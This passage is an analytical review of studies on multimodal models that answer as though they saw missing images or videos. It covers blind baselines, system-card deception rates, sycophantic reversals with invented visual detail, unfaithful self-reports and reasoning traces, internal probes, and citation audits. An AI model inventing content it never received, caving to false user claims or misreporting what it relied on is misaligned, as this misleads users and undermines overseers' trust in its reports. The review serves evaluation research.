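Despite its name, the mirage score is based on right answers rather than false claims, so it is a form of blind baseline. The four models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro. Two of the six benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, used video, and the models normally received up to 50 frames per video. The other four used still images from academic subjects (MMMU-Pro), microscopy (MicroVQA), and medicine (VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA-MM). Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the visual input. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

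Lucky guesses inflate these scores. VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that flips a coin scores 50%. If its accuracy with images is 70%, its mirage score is 71%, even though it learned nothing from the text. The same problem affects the paper's most striking claim, that every model scored more points without images than the images added. If b is accuracy without images and v is accuracy with them, the claim is that

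b > v − b

which is the same as a mirage score above 50%. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing meets this condition for any v below 100%.

The paper's own counts of right answers also contradict the claim for Gemini 3 Pro. They imply these mirage scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 71 | 71 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 67 | 75 | 49 |
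| MMMU-Pro | 63 | 73 | 55 |

On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run than the published mirage scores. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them. It may have depended less on the text, or declined to answer more often when it had no image.

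### Is pretending different from guessing?

In blind tests such as those by Zhang and colleagues, researchers tell the model that the video is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues argue that this underestimates how much a model can answer without seeing anything. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without images, under two sets of instructions. In "mirage mode", they gave the usual instructions to answer from the image. In "guess mode", they also told the model that the image had been removed, and asked for its best guess and the reason for it.

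Accuracy was lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 of 30 subjects, guess mode in five, and the two tied in the other two. If both sets of instructions worked equally well, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though it has an image.

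A simpler explanation is that the model treats the usual prompt as an exam. The instructions described the model as an expert, named the benchmark and required exactly one answer. A student whose exam paper lacked a figure would probably also pick something. In another experiment, naming the benchmark alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. That suggests the exam format helps a model apply what it learned from similar questions, or recall the exact questions. Telling the model that the image is missing may simply make the prompt less like the exams in its training data.

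The comparison can't separate these explanations because guess mode changed several things at once. The model was told that the image was missing, allowed to guess and asked for a written reason, any of which could have affected accuracy. Telling a model to guess can also raise its accuracy instead of lowering it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better on Video-MME when Zhang and colleagues told it to guess instead of refusing. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model can answer from the text alone should therefore try both prompts and use the higher score.

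The exam explanation works less well for Phantom-0, where no instruction required an answer. Even there, many questions sound as if they came from a test, for example "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide." A cleaner experiment would keep the exam format and change only the sentence about the missing image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred their account of the mechanism, and probes of a model's internal activity may provide better evidence.

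### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To find out how well a model could score by guessing, Asadi and colleagues trained a "super-guesser" from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that accepts only text. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, a benchmark of roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers beforehand. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions from the benchmark's public training set, without the X-rays.

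The super-guesser was tested on questions it hadn't trained on. It outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by an average of more than ten percentage points. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The result is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions reveals many answers. It is much weaker evidence about the models and radiologists that the super-guesser beat, because the super-guesser had 100,000 examples from which to learn the benchmark's patterns and the radiologists had no such practice. Brown and colleagues found the same kind of advantage when they trained text-only models on other benchmarks. The super-guesser's explanations matter more for judging whether a model watched a video. It learned to write convincing accounts of X-rays without any visual ability, so such an account is not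 evidence that a model looked at the X-ray.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which works in three steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training data and the removed questions, and then removes whatever that model can answer too. Without this step, the results for three models were:

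| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5, 15.4 | 63.5, 22.1 | 68.8, 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5, 41.1 | 65.9, 39.1 | 77.8, 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0, 67.1 | 68.0, 68.2 | 81.0, 72.8 |

Like other filters that delete every question a model gets right, B-Clean removes lucky guesses along with real leaks. It keeps only questions that all three models guessed wrong, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on MicroVQA even with the images.

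B-Clean also discards much of the evidence that a model uses images. On MicroVQA, the images gave Gemini 3 Pro a net gain of about 382 right answers, but only about 56 of these were on questions that B-Clean kept. The other 326 were on questions it removed. Gemini 3 Pro needed the image for many of those questions, but B-Clean removed them because another model had guessed the answer without it.

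The changes in ranking were small. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but the final gaps between them were about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning. They also don't claim that models never use images.

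### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the model and the safety tests the company ran on it. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts from scientific papers. It classified 87% of responses from o3, its previous reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, including images, from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. Asadi and colleagues still found high mirage rates for GPT-5 on Phantom-0, so the improvement evidently didn't extend to every kind of request with a missing image. The two tests used different questions, judges and settings, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

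The problem returned four months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, divided the test into prompts with strict output rules, such as answering with only an integer, and prompts with lenient rules.

| Model | All prompts (%) | Strict output rules (%) | Lenient output rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3 | 34.1 |
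| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8 | 54 |

OpenAI says the rise occurred partly because GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions over declining to answer. This supports the view that models often answer because the prompt seems to require an answer. But instruction-following can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also failed more often than GPT-5.1 when the output rules were lenient.

The rise from 9% to 34% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the GPT-5 card counted responses classified as deceptive, whereas the GPT-5.2 card describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A bare integer is an attempted answer, but it doesn't describe a chart. A user who had asked for only an integer would still have no warning that the chart was missing.

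OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) no longer give a separate rate for missing images. They instead estimate deception on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. This estimate is more useful for judging how often users encounter deception overall, but it can hide a failure that occurs only when an upload goes wrong. For example, GPT-5.2's deception rate on real traffic was 1.6%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1, even though its missing-image failures increased.

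The alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a similar situation, in which a task requires a web search but the model has no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. However, a model that reports a broken tool won't necessarily report a missing image. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate with broken browsing tools stayed near 9%, while the failure rates with missing images rose sharply.

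### Anthropic's test of missing inputs

Anthropic runs a broader test of what it calls input hallucinations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test uses two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that requires tools the model doesn't have. In the other, an attachment is missing or a placeholder is unfilled.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 93.8% of the prompts with missing content, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%. Their failure rates of about 6% and 8% are far below those on Phantom-0, but the prompts are different. The missing attachment may be a contract or a spreadsheet, and a model that doesn't invent the contents of a missing document may still describe a photograph it was never given.

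### Why models answer, and how training can stop them

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to notice a missing image. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer A, given a question Q and an image V. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

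H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, given first the question alone and then the question and image together. I is the information about the answer that the image adds beyond the question. When the questions mostly determine the answers, I is small, and a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it.

Training data also rarely contain a question whose image is missing, so nothing teaches the model how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

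p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model has learned to assign to each image v, given the question q. On this account, imagining an image is a way of guessing. The formula is an assumption, and the researchers didn't observe this process inside a model.

Their experiments suggest that models need training examples with unusable images to learn when not to answer. They tested ten open models on 1,000 questions from ten fields, one of which used video frames. They paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and an image from another field. They then trained the models on other questions to answer only when the image was right. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with a black or wrong image. Afterward, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%.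 General training in refusal didn't have this effect.

The training eliminated mirages for black images. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray. People also found these cases the hardest to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

The trained models also declined some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs, the same model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. A model that always declined would have a mirage rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the model declines when the image is there.

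Developers can also check for mirages while a system is running. Software can confirm that a file is attached before calling the model, which catches a failed upload but not a blank or wrong file. To catch those, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without the image. They report that a system for heart images with this kind of check had a mirage rate of zero and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

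### Blank and missing videos

Tests with video have mostly used black frames or unrelated footage instead of leaving the video out. Sethuraman and colleagues also asked models the questions from their cooking test after giving them only ten seconds of black frames, and the correct response was to decline to answer. In another version, they used real video unrelated to the question, and the correct response was to report that the action was absent.

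| | Black video (%) | Unrelated video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 18.1 | 20.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually detected when a video was the wrong one but rarely detected an all-black one, while GPT-5-nano did the opposite, so neither test can replace the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have treated real but irrelevant footage as evidence against the question, and black frames as no evidence.

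Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on longer black videos, responding correctly only 1.0% of the time at 45 seconds. GPT-5-nano, which received the same number of frames regardless of video length, stayed at about 56%. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that the growing number of empty visual tokens caused the decline. If so, black frames test something different from a missing video, which produces no visual tokens. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they offered Gemini 2.0 Flash "none of the above" as an answer to questions about black frames.

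The findings on still images probably apply best to video when no part of the video reaches the model. The model then receives only text, as it does when an image is missing, and the main difference is that the question mentions a video. The mirage scores on Video-MME and Video-MMMU fit this expectation, because models could only earn them by answering questions about absent videos. But those prompts required models to choose among options, and the scores count right answers. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would describe an absent video if a user simply asked what happened in it.

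The findings from images carry over less well when a video arrives incomplete. The frames may fail to load while the subtitles get through, or the sampled frames may miss the relevant event. *Phantom-0* has no equivalent of either case, because it gives the model only a question about a missing photograph and no other record of the scene. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly used images to study whether models decline to answer, and that video benchmarks have inherited those methods. Its test, ClueProbe, uses videos that show the scene but not the answer, and changes either the question or the video to see which one the response follows.

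A video version of Phantom-0 would use open-ended questions and allow the model to decline to answer. The evaluator would ask each question under five conditions: the right video, no video, black frames, an unrelated video, and subtitles alone. They would then need to measure how often each model describes events absent from its input and how often it declines to answer when given the right video.

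## Self-reports and internal signals of whether a model looked

The tests described so far change a model's input and compare its answers. Someone who has only one answer may be unable to rerun the model, but can ask it what the answer was based on. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also check that activity for signs that the model used the picture. Both methods are useful only if their results match how the model behaves when its input changes.

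### Asking a model what it needed

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested how well ten models could describe their own dependence on an input. Each task had two inputs, though none used video:

- In mm-IMDb, the model lists a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster.
- In two IsoBench tasks, parity and max-flow, it solves a mathematical problem given both as text and as a picture with the same information.
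- In GoldenView, it answers a question about a driving scene from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

To withhold an input, they took it out of the message and, except in GoldenView, out of the prompt's list of inputs. A model with one input had to answer, predict the answer it would give with both, and state whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then ran it with both inputs and compared:

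predicted change = 1[predicted answer with both ≠ answer with one]

actual change = 1[actual answer with both ≠ answer with one]

Each bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they don't. The comparison measures whether a model describes its own behavior correctly, even if its answers are wrong. The table gives medians over the ten models and the two ways of withholding an input. The last column shows how often a model had called its input insufficient in cases where its answer then changed.

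| Task | Predicted change (%) | Actual change (%) | Changes with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mm-IMDb | 9.6 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| IsoBench parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| IsoBench max-flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| GoldenView | 1.8 | 28.7 | 58.6 |

The models' answers changed more than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and available input. In the other two, no answers changed. This held for the small open models and for the two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One of the commercial models predicted the most change, 51.4% on mm-IMDb, while no open model predicted more than 38.2%.

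The gap between predicted and actual change makes models' self-assessments look less accurate than they are. A model that hasn't seen a poster has little basis for predicting a specific new answer. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to its genre list staying the same after it sees the poster, and spreads the other 60% over many possible lists. Its best single prediction is still its current list, even though it rates a change as more likely than not. The model's statement about whether its input is sufficient is a fairer test, because it can report that it needs more information without naming a new answer.

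Those statements were informative on some tasks but not others. On mm-IMDb, when models called their input insufficient, the answer changed in 77.6% of cases, not much more than the 70.1% for all inputs. On GoldenView, it changed in every such case, compared with 28.7% overall, but GoldenView has only 55 questions.

Models may also fail to predict changes because their answers are unstable. For the eight open models, Javadov and colleagues measured how often an answer changed when they added a self-report request but kept the same single input, and how often it changed when they restored the missing input but kept the plain prompt.

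| Task | Only the prompt changed (%) | Only the input changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mm-IMDb | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| IsoBench parity | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| IsoBench max-flow | 17.4 | 26.0 |
| GoldenView | 19.0 | 26.2 |

On mm-IMDb, where an answer counts as changed if it gains or loses a single genre, changing the prompt altered answers about as often as adding a poster or plot summary did. When a model fails to predict such a change, the cause may therefore be the prompt rather than a misjudgment of what the missing input contains.

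The predictions also depended on the prompt, which told models to repeat their answer if the other input would add nothing. Removing that instruction raised the median predicted change on mm-IMDb from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models tested, still well below the actual change of 68.8%.

IsoBench shows how a model can correctly judge that a picture contains enough information to solve a problem, yet be wrong about whether it can solve the problem from that picture. The picture contains everything the text does, but on max-flow problems, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% from the text and 73.4% from the picture, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.3% and 39.1%.

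In a second test, models received both inputs and named the answer each one alone would have led to. On mm-IMDb, their statements implied in 14.3% of cases that neither input alone would have produced the same answer as both together. When the researchers supplied the inputs separately, this was true in 38.0% of cases. On max-flow, the models' statements implied in 88.3% of cases that either input alone would have produced the same answer, but this was true in only 54.6%.

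Self-reports were better at locating evidence. On GoldenView, when a model's statements singled out one set of cameras, 97.3% of the time it was the set that annotators had marked as decisive. That doesn't prove the answer depended on those cameras, since a model may be able to infer from the question where the evidence should be.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts a model's account of a video may simply challenge it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, measured how often this makes a model abandon a correct answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Their test set, GasVideo-1000, has 1,013 questions about videos. These are the shares of correct answers that became wrong after the user's reply:

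| User's reply | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Qwen3-VL-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement contradicting the answer | 54.8 | 71.9 |
| The same, with instructions to trust the video | 8.7 | 64.0 |
| "Are you sure?" | 7.6 | 17.4 |

The models also invented evidence for their new answers. Qwen3-VL correctly described a woman as having short hair, but after the user denied it, the model described strands falling past her shoulders. In another case, it described a clear blue sky in place of an indoor arena. More visual detail after a challenge therefore doesn't show that the model looked again.

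The neutral question did much less damage, though the reported figures may be lower than they would be in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues list them under the default instructions, but the same table's results for two harsher replies also appear elsewhere in the paper under the instructions to trust the video. It is therefore unclear which instructions the models had.

If a model withdraws true and false answers equally often when asked "Are you sure?", its reaction is not evidence of what it saw. A test of this question therefore also needs to measure how often the model withdraws false answers. The published scores imply that no wrong answers became right, probably because the researchers challenged only correct ones.

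In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted two short action clips into a longer video, and a user claimed that one action came first. In a twin video, they swapped the clips, which made the same claim false. They could also shift the sampling so that the model's 16 frames included both actions or neither. The table shows results for five of the nine models when the frames included both actions.

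| Model | Order right without a claim (%) | Accepts a true claim (%) | Accepts a false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 77 | 26 |
| Molmo2-8B | 83 | 99 | 87 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78 | 99 | 95 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73 | 95 | 82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51 | 97 | 97 |

Molmo2 was the best at identifying the order of the actions, but it still accepted 87% of false claims. Agreeing with a false claim therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the events. When the frames included neither action, each model accepted true and false claims equally often because the frames from the two videos were identical.

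Cao and colleagues propose a check that ignores the user's claim. The model answers once with the frames in order and once with them reversed, and the evaluator calculates

R = average of [P(A first, frames in order) − P(A first, frames reversed)]

where P is the probability the model gives to action A coming first, and the average covers several samples of frames. A model that favors A regardless of the video might give 0.9 both times, so R is 0. A model that reads the order might give 0.9 and 0.2, so R is 0.7. If R is between −0.3 and 0.3, the system samples more frames or declines to answer.

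The five models that could read the order answered 47% to 85% of the videos under this rule, and 92% to 100% of those answers were right. Declining the hard cases explains only part of the improvement. If InternVL3 had guessed on the videos it declined, it would have scored about 83%, compared with 71% when it always answered from 32 frames. The check works only for questions whose answer reverses when the video is reversed, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.3 to suit these models.

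### Probing internal activity for mirages

A model that describes an absent image might also answer from imagination when the image is present, but its output wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. To make the labels, they ran each question with and without its image:

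1. If both responses gave the same answer and had a word similarity above 0.7, they labeled the response with the image "mirage-like".
2. If the model without the image expressed uncertainty because it was missing, or declined to answer, they labeled the response with the image "non-mirage-like".
3. They left out cases that fit neither rule.

Different topics could have made the labels easy to predict, so they had a language model rephrase each question four times. They then paired versions of the same question, about the same image, that had received opposite labels. As a control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier to predict the label from the words of the response alone. Chance accuracy is about 50%. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, using activations from the main pathway between layers.

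| Model and benchmark | Words only (%) | Activations with the image (%) | Difference between activations with and without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The probes in the middle column always beat the control, but by only 1.3 points in one case and 3.0 in another. On a larger set of examples without matched pairs, the control beat the same kind of probe for both models on all three benchmarks.

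The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. The label depends partly on whether the model answered or objected without the image, and the activations recorded without the image probably include that response. If so, the probe may only have to recognize an objection to predict the label.

The label is also a poor measure of whether the model looked at the picture. Suppose a model guesses without a picture that a dashboard shows 55, then reads 55 from the picture and words both responses alike. The label is "mirage-like", although the model looked. The opposite error can also occur, since a model may object to a missing picture but still answer from the question's wording when given one. The probes may therefore detect which questions make a model notice a missing image. Researchers could get a better label by editing the picture so that the correct answer changes and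 recording whether the model's answer changes to match.

Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is a proxy and the result a correlation. They suggest that mirages have two causes: sometimes the model answers from the text, and sometimes it forms a false image internally. To measure how much the text helps, they define the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log P(right answer, given the question) − log P(right answer, given only "What is the answer?")

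For Ovis, the average index was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Because the text helps little on VQA-RAD, the researchers infer that mirages there mostly involve false images. But a low index shows only that the question didn't point to the right answer, not that the model imagined a picture. The probes therefore don't show whether a model without an image imagines one or treats the prompt as an exam.

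### Tracing information from frames to answer

In each layer of a language model, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. In a method called attention knockout, researchers block this flow between chosen tokens and measure how the answer changes. Because a knockout changes the computation, it can show that a route affects the answer, whereas a probe shows only that information is present.

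Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, blocked all information flow from the video frames to the text tokens. The models kept between 48% and 70% of their normal scores, much as they might in a blind test. When the researchers blocked the flow only after the first 60% of the layers, scores barely changed, because the text tokens already contained the necessary visual information by that point.

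*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traced the route of visual information more closely in two open models that had to choose between a true and a false description of a video. Blocking the flow of visual information to the question and options lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about causes by 15.5 points, while blocking only the direct flow from the frames to the response raised it by 0.25 points. A monitor that checked whether a model attended to the frames while writing its answer could therefore wrongly classify the model as having ignored them.

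Links between frames probably matter more for some questions than for others. Gou and colleagues found that blocking these links in every layer had little effect on MVBench, EgoSchema and Video-MME. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) blocked them in only the first half of a model's layers, and accuracy on five TVBench tasks fell by 18% to 61%. TVBench was built to require following events through time, whereas models can answer many questions in the other three benchmarks even when the frames are shuffled. But Kim and colleagues counted only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so its accuracy could only fall.

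When the model answered wrongly, visual information reached the option it chose by much the same route as in correct answers. The errors seemed to arise earlier, while the model was building its representation of the video. A normal flow of information is therefore evidence that the model used the frames, but not that it understood them.

Internal measurements can also differ from the answer a user would get. On questions about time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 77% when it chose a letter, but 43% when Testa and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two full sentences, as their tracing required. Part of the gap probably came from a preference for certain wordings, such as "before" over "after".

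### Comparing statements, reasoning traces and internal signals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace may reveal an influence that the final answer omits, but not reliably. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Javadov et al., 2026) found that misleading text swayed models even when the picture was sufficient, and that how clearly their traces showed this varied by type of model. A trace that cites a caption is some evidence that the model relied on it, but a model may have relied on the caption even if its trace cites only the picture. Models also write traces about images they never received.

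A model may even use the picture for its explanation when it didn't use it for its answer. Javadov and colleagues cite work by Parcalabescu and Frank, who found that images contributed more to models' explanations than to their answers. Reasoning before answering didn't make self-reports more accurate. In two Gemma models, it shifted the gap between predicted and actual change by a median of only 0.2 points.

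The methods differ in which of the three meanings of "watched" they can support:

| Evidence | The video reached the model | The answer depended on it | The description is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's statement | An admission that it is missing is a useful warning, but a claim to have seen it is weak evidence | Weak until someone changes the input | Needs checking against the footage |
| Reasoning trace | Weak, since models write traces about absent images | Can reveal reliance on text but can't rule it out | Needs checking against the footage |
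| Probe | Not tested by the probes above | Only as good as its training labels | Not tested by the probes above |
| Attention knockout | Logs of the input are simpler | Strong for the model and questions tested | No, because wrong answers can use the same routes |

Attention knockout gives the strongest evidence of dependence, but it requires access to the model's internal computation. The studies above used open models, most with about 7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't use knockout on a commercial model they reach only through an app or API, so they still have to change the video and compare the answers.

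## Audits of deployed systems that describe or cite online videos

When someone pastes a YouTube link into a chatbot, the product determines what the model receives, which may be frames, sound, captions or only the title, whereas an evaluator who calls a model directly can choose what to send. One such product, Ask YouTube, answers questions about the video a person is viewing. It had more than 140 million users in June 2026, according to figures from Google's chief executive reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. In October, Romero (2026) reported in *YouTube's contextual AI search rolls out to all users* that a search version had opened to everyone using the mobile apps in the United States. By the end of November, the tool also covered some live streams, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Ask YouTube now lets you catch up on live streams*.

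### The audit of Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. They sent the model 1,000 health questions, 109 finance questions and 1,000 general-knowledge questions, and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos, which the model found itself. They kept only claims of at least 60 characters that cited a single video.

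For each video, the researchers made a transcript with speech recognition software and collected the title, description and upload date. Three language models then each judged whether this text supported the claim. Any model that found the claim unsupported also chose a type of error. "Unverifiable" meant the claim contained a specific detail missing from the text, and "overstated" meant the claim exaggerated what the text said.

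Gemini 3 Flash found between 3.8% and 6.0% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject, and Grok 4.1 Fast between 3.7% and 6.5%. GPT-5.2 found between 12.2% and 18.7%. The headline range of 3.7% to 18.7% therefore reflects the strictness of the judge more than the subject of the question. Multiplying the published error rates by the share of each error type shows where the judges differed on the general-knowledge claims:

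| Judge | Unverifiable (% of claims) | Contradicted (% of claims) | Overstated (% of claims) | All unsupported (% of claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 18.7 |

The judges nearly agreed on how many claims contained untraceable details or contradicted the video. Almost all of the gap comes from GPT-5.2's stricter standard for exaggeration. Some exaggerations were clear enough for all three judges to reject, such as a claim that about 40% of cases of an eye cancer are caused by a mutation inherited from a parent. The video said that a faulty gene causes about 40% of cases, and that the fault can be inherited or acquired.

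The error types are less reliable than the overall verdicts. In one video, a speaker says 19% of autistic people in a study belonged to a certain group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 14%. That looks like a contradiction, but GPT-5.2 labeled the claim overstated and Grok labeled it unverifiable.

All three judges agreed on whether a claim was supported 87.7% of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because each judge accepted most claims. On the general-knowledge claims, all three agreed 85.0% of the time, compared with about 71% if each had flagged claims at random at the rates above.

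Two human annotators also labeled 203 claims between them. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled, and the judges matched one or the other on 80.4% to 95.0%. The second annotator's sample included 51 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged, 46 of them correctly, and 50 that it had accepted, all correctly. Zero errors in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among accepted claims. Since Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 95% of all the claims, the true share of unsupported claims could be about twice the share it flagged.

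### Wording that departs from the transcript

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also examined which claims the judges tended to reject. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability p that a claim is unsupported to several measured properties X of the claim:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ

A negative coefficient β means claims with more of that property were less likely to be judged unsupported. The two clearest predictors were noun overlap, the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear in the video's text, and the similarity in meaning between the claim and the transcript. Their coefficients were negative for every judge and subject, from −1.6 to −3.1 for noun overlap and −2.1 to −11.6 for similarity. For general-knowledge claims judged by GPT-5.2, raising the overlap from half of the noun phrases to all of them cut the odds of an unsupported verdict by about 56%. Longer claims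 were judged unsupported more often. Similarity to the title made no consistent difference.

The researchers suggest that the model adds details from its general knowledge when it departs from what is said in the video. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also result from the method, because the judges compared each claim with the transcript and were bound to reject more of the claims that differed from it. If Gemini had correctly read a detail off a chart that nobody mentioned aloud, that claim would also have had low overlap with the transcript and a higher risk of rejection. The regression therefore can't separate details the model invented from details it saw.

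### What the judges couldn't see

The judges' instructions included the sentence "You cannot see the visuals" and said that a claim was unverifiable if it gave colors or numbers missing from the text. A claim that correctly gave the color of a pill shown on screen would therefore count as an error unless the text mentioned the color.

To measure the effect of this rule, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 1,028 claims, half of which had been judged unsupported. It accepted 624 (62.6%) of the 997 claims it could process. That is about 125 more than half, equal to a quarter of the unsupported claims. Most of the unsupported claims remained unsupported even when the judge had the video.

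This result does not justify reducing the published error rates by a quarter. The 125 is a net change, and accepted claims outnumbered rejected ones by about 20 to 1 in Gemini 3 Flash's original verdicts. If the pictures had disproved slightly more than 1% of the accepted claims, that would have canceled the reduction. The judge was also a video model from the same family as the audited model. It cited visual evidence in 16.0% of its decisions, but this is its own account of what it used.

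A supported claim is even weaker evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro watched anything. A system that read only transcripts and copied them carefully could get a perfect score in this audit. The questions also tended to be about facts that people state aloud, such as the causes of a disease. Gemini may even have produced many of the answers from its training and then found videos that agreed with them. To estimate how often that happens, an auditor could check each claim against a different video on the same subject. If these videos support the claims almost as often as the cited ones do, support from a cited video is weak evidence that the claim came from it.

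The audit is therefore good evidence about whether users can trust a citation, which is what it was designed to measure, but it doesn't measure how often the product described pictures it had never received.

### The GDELT trial of Bard

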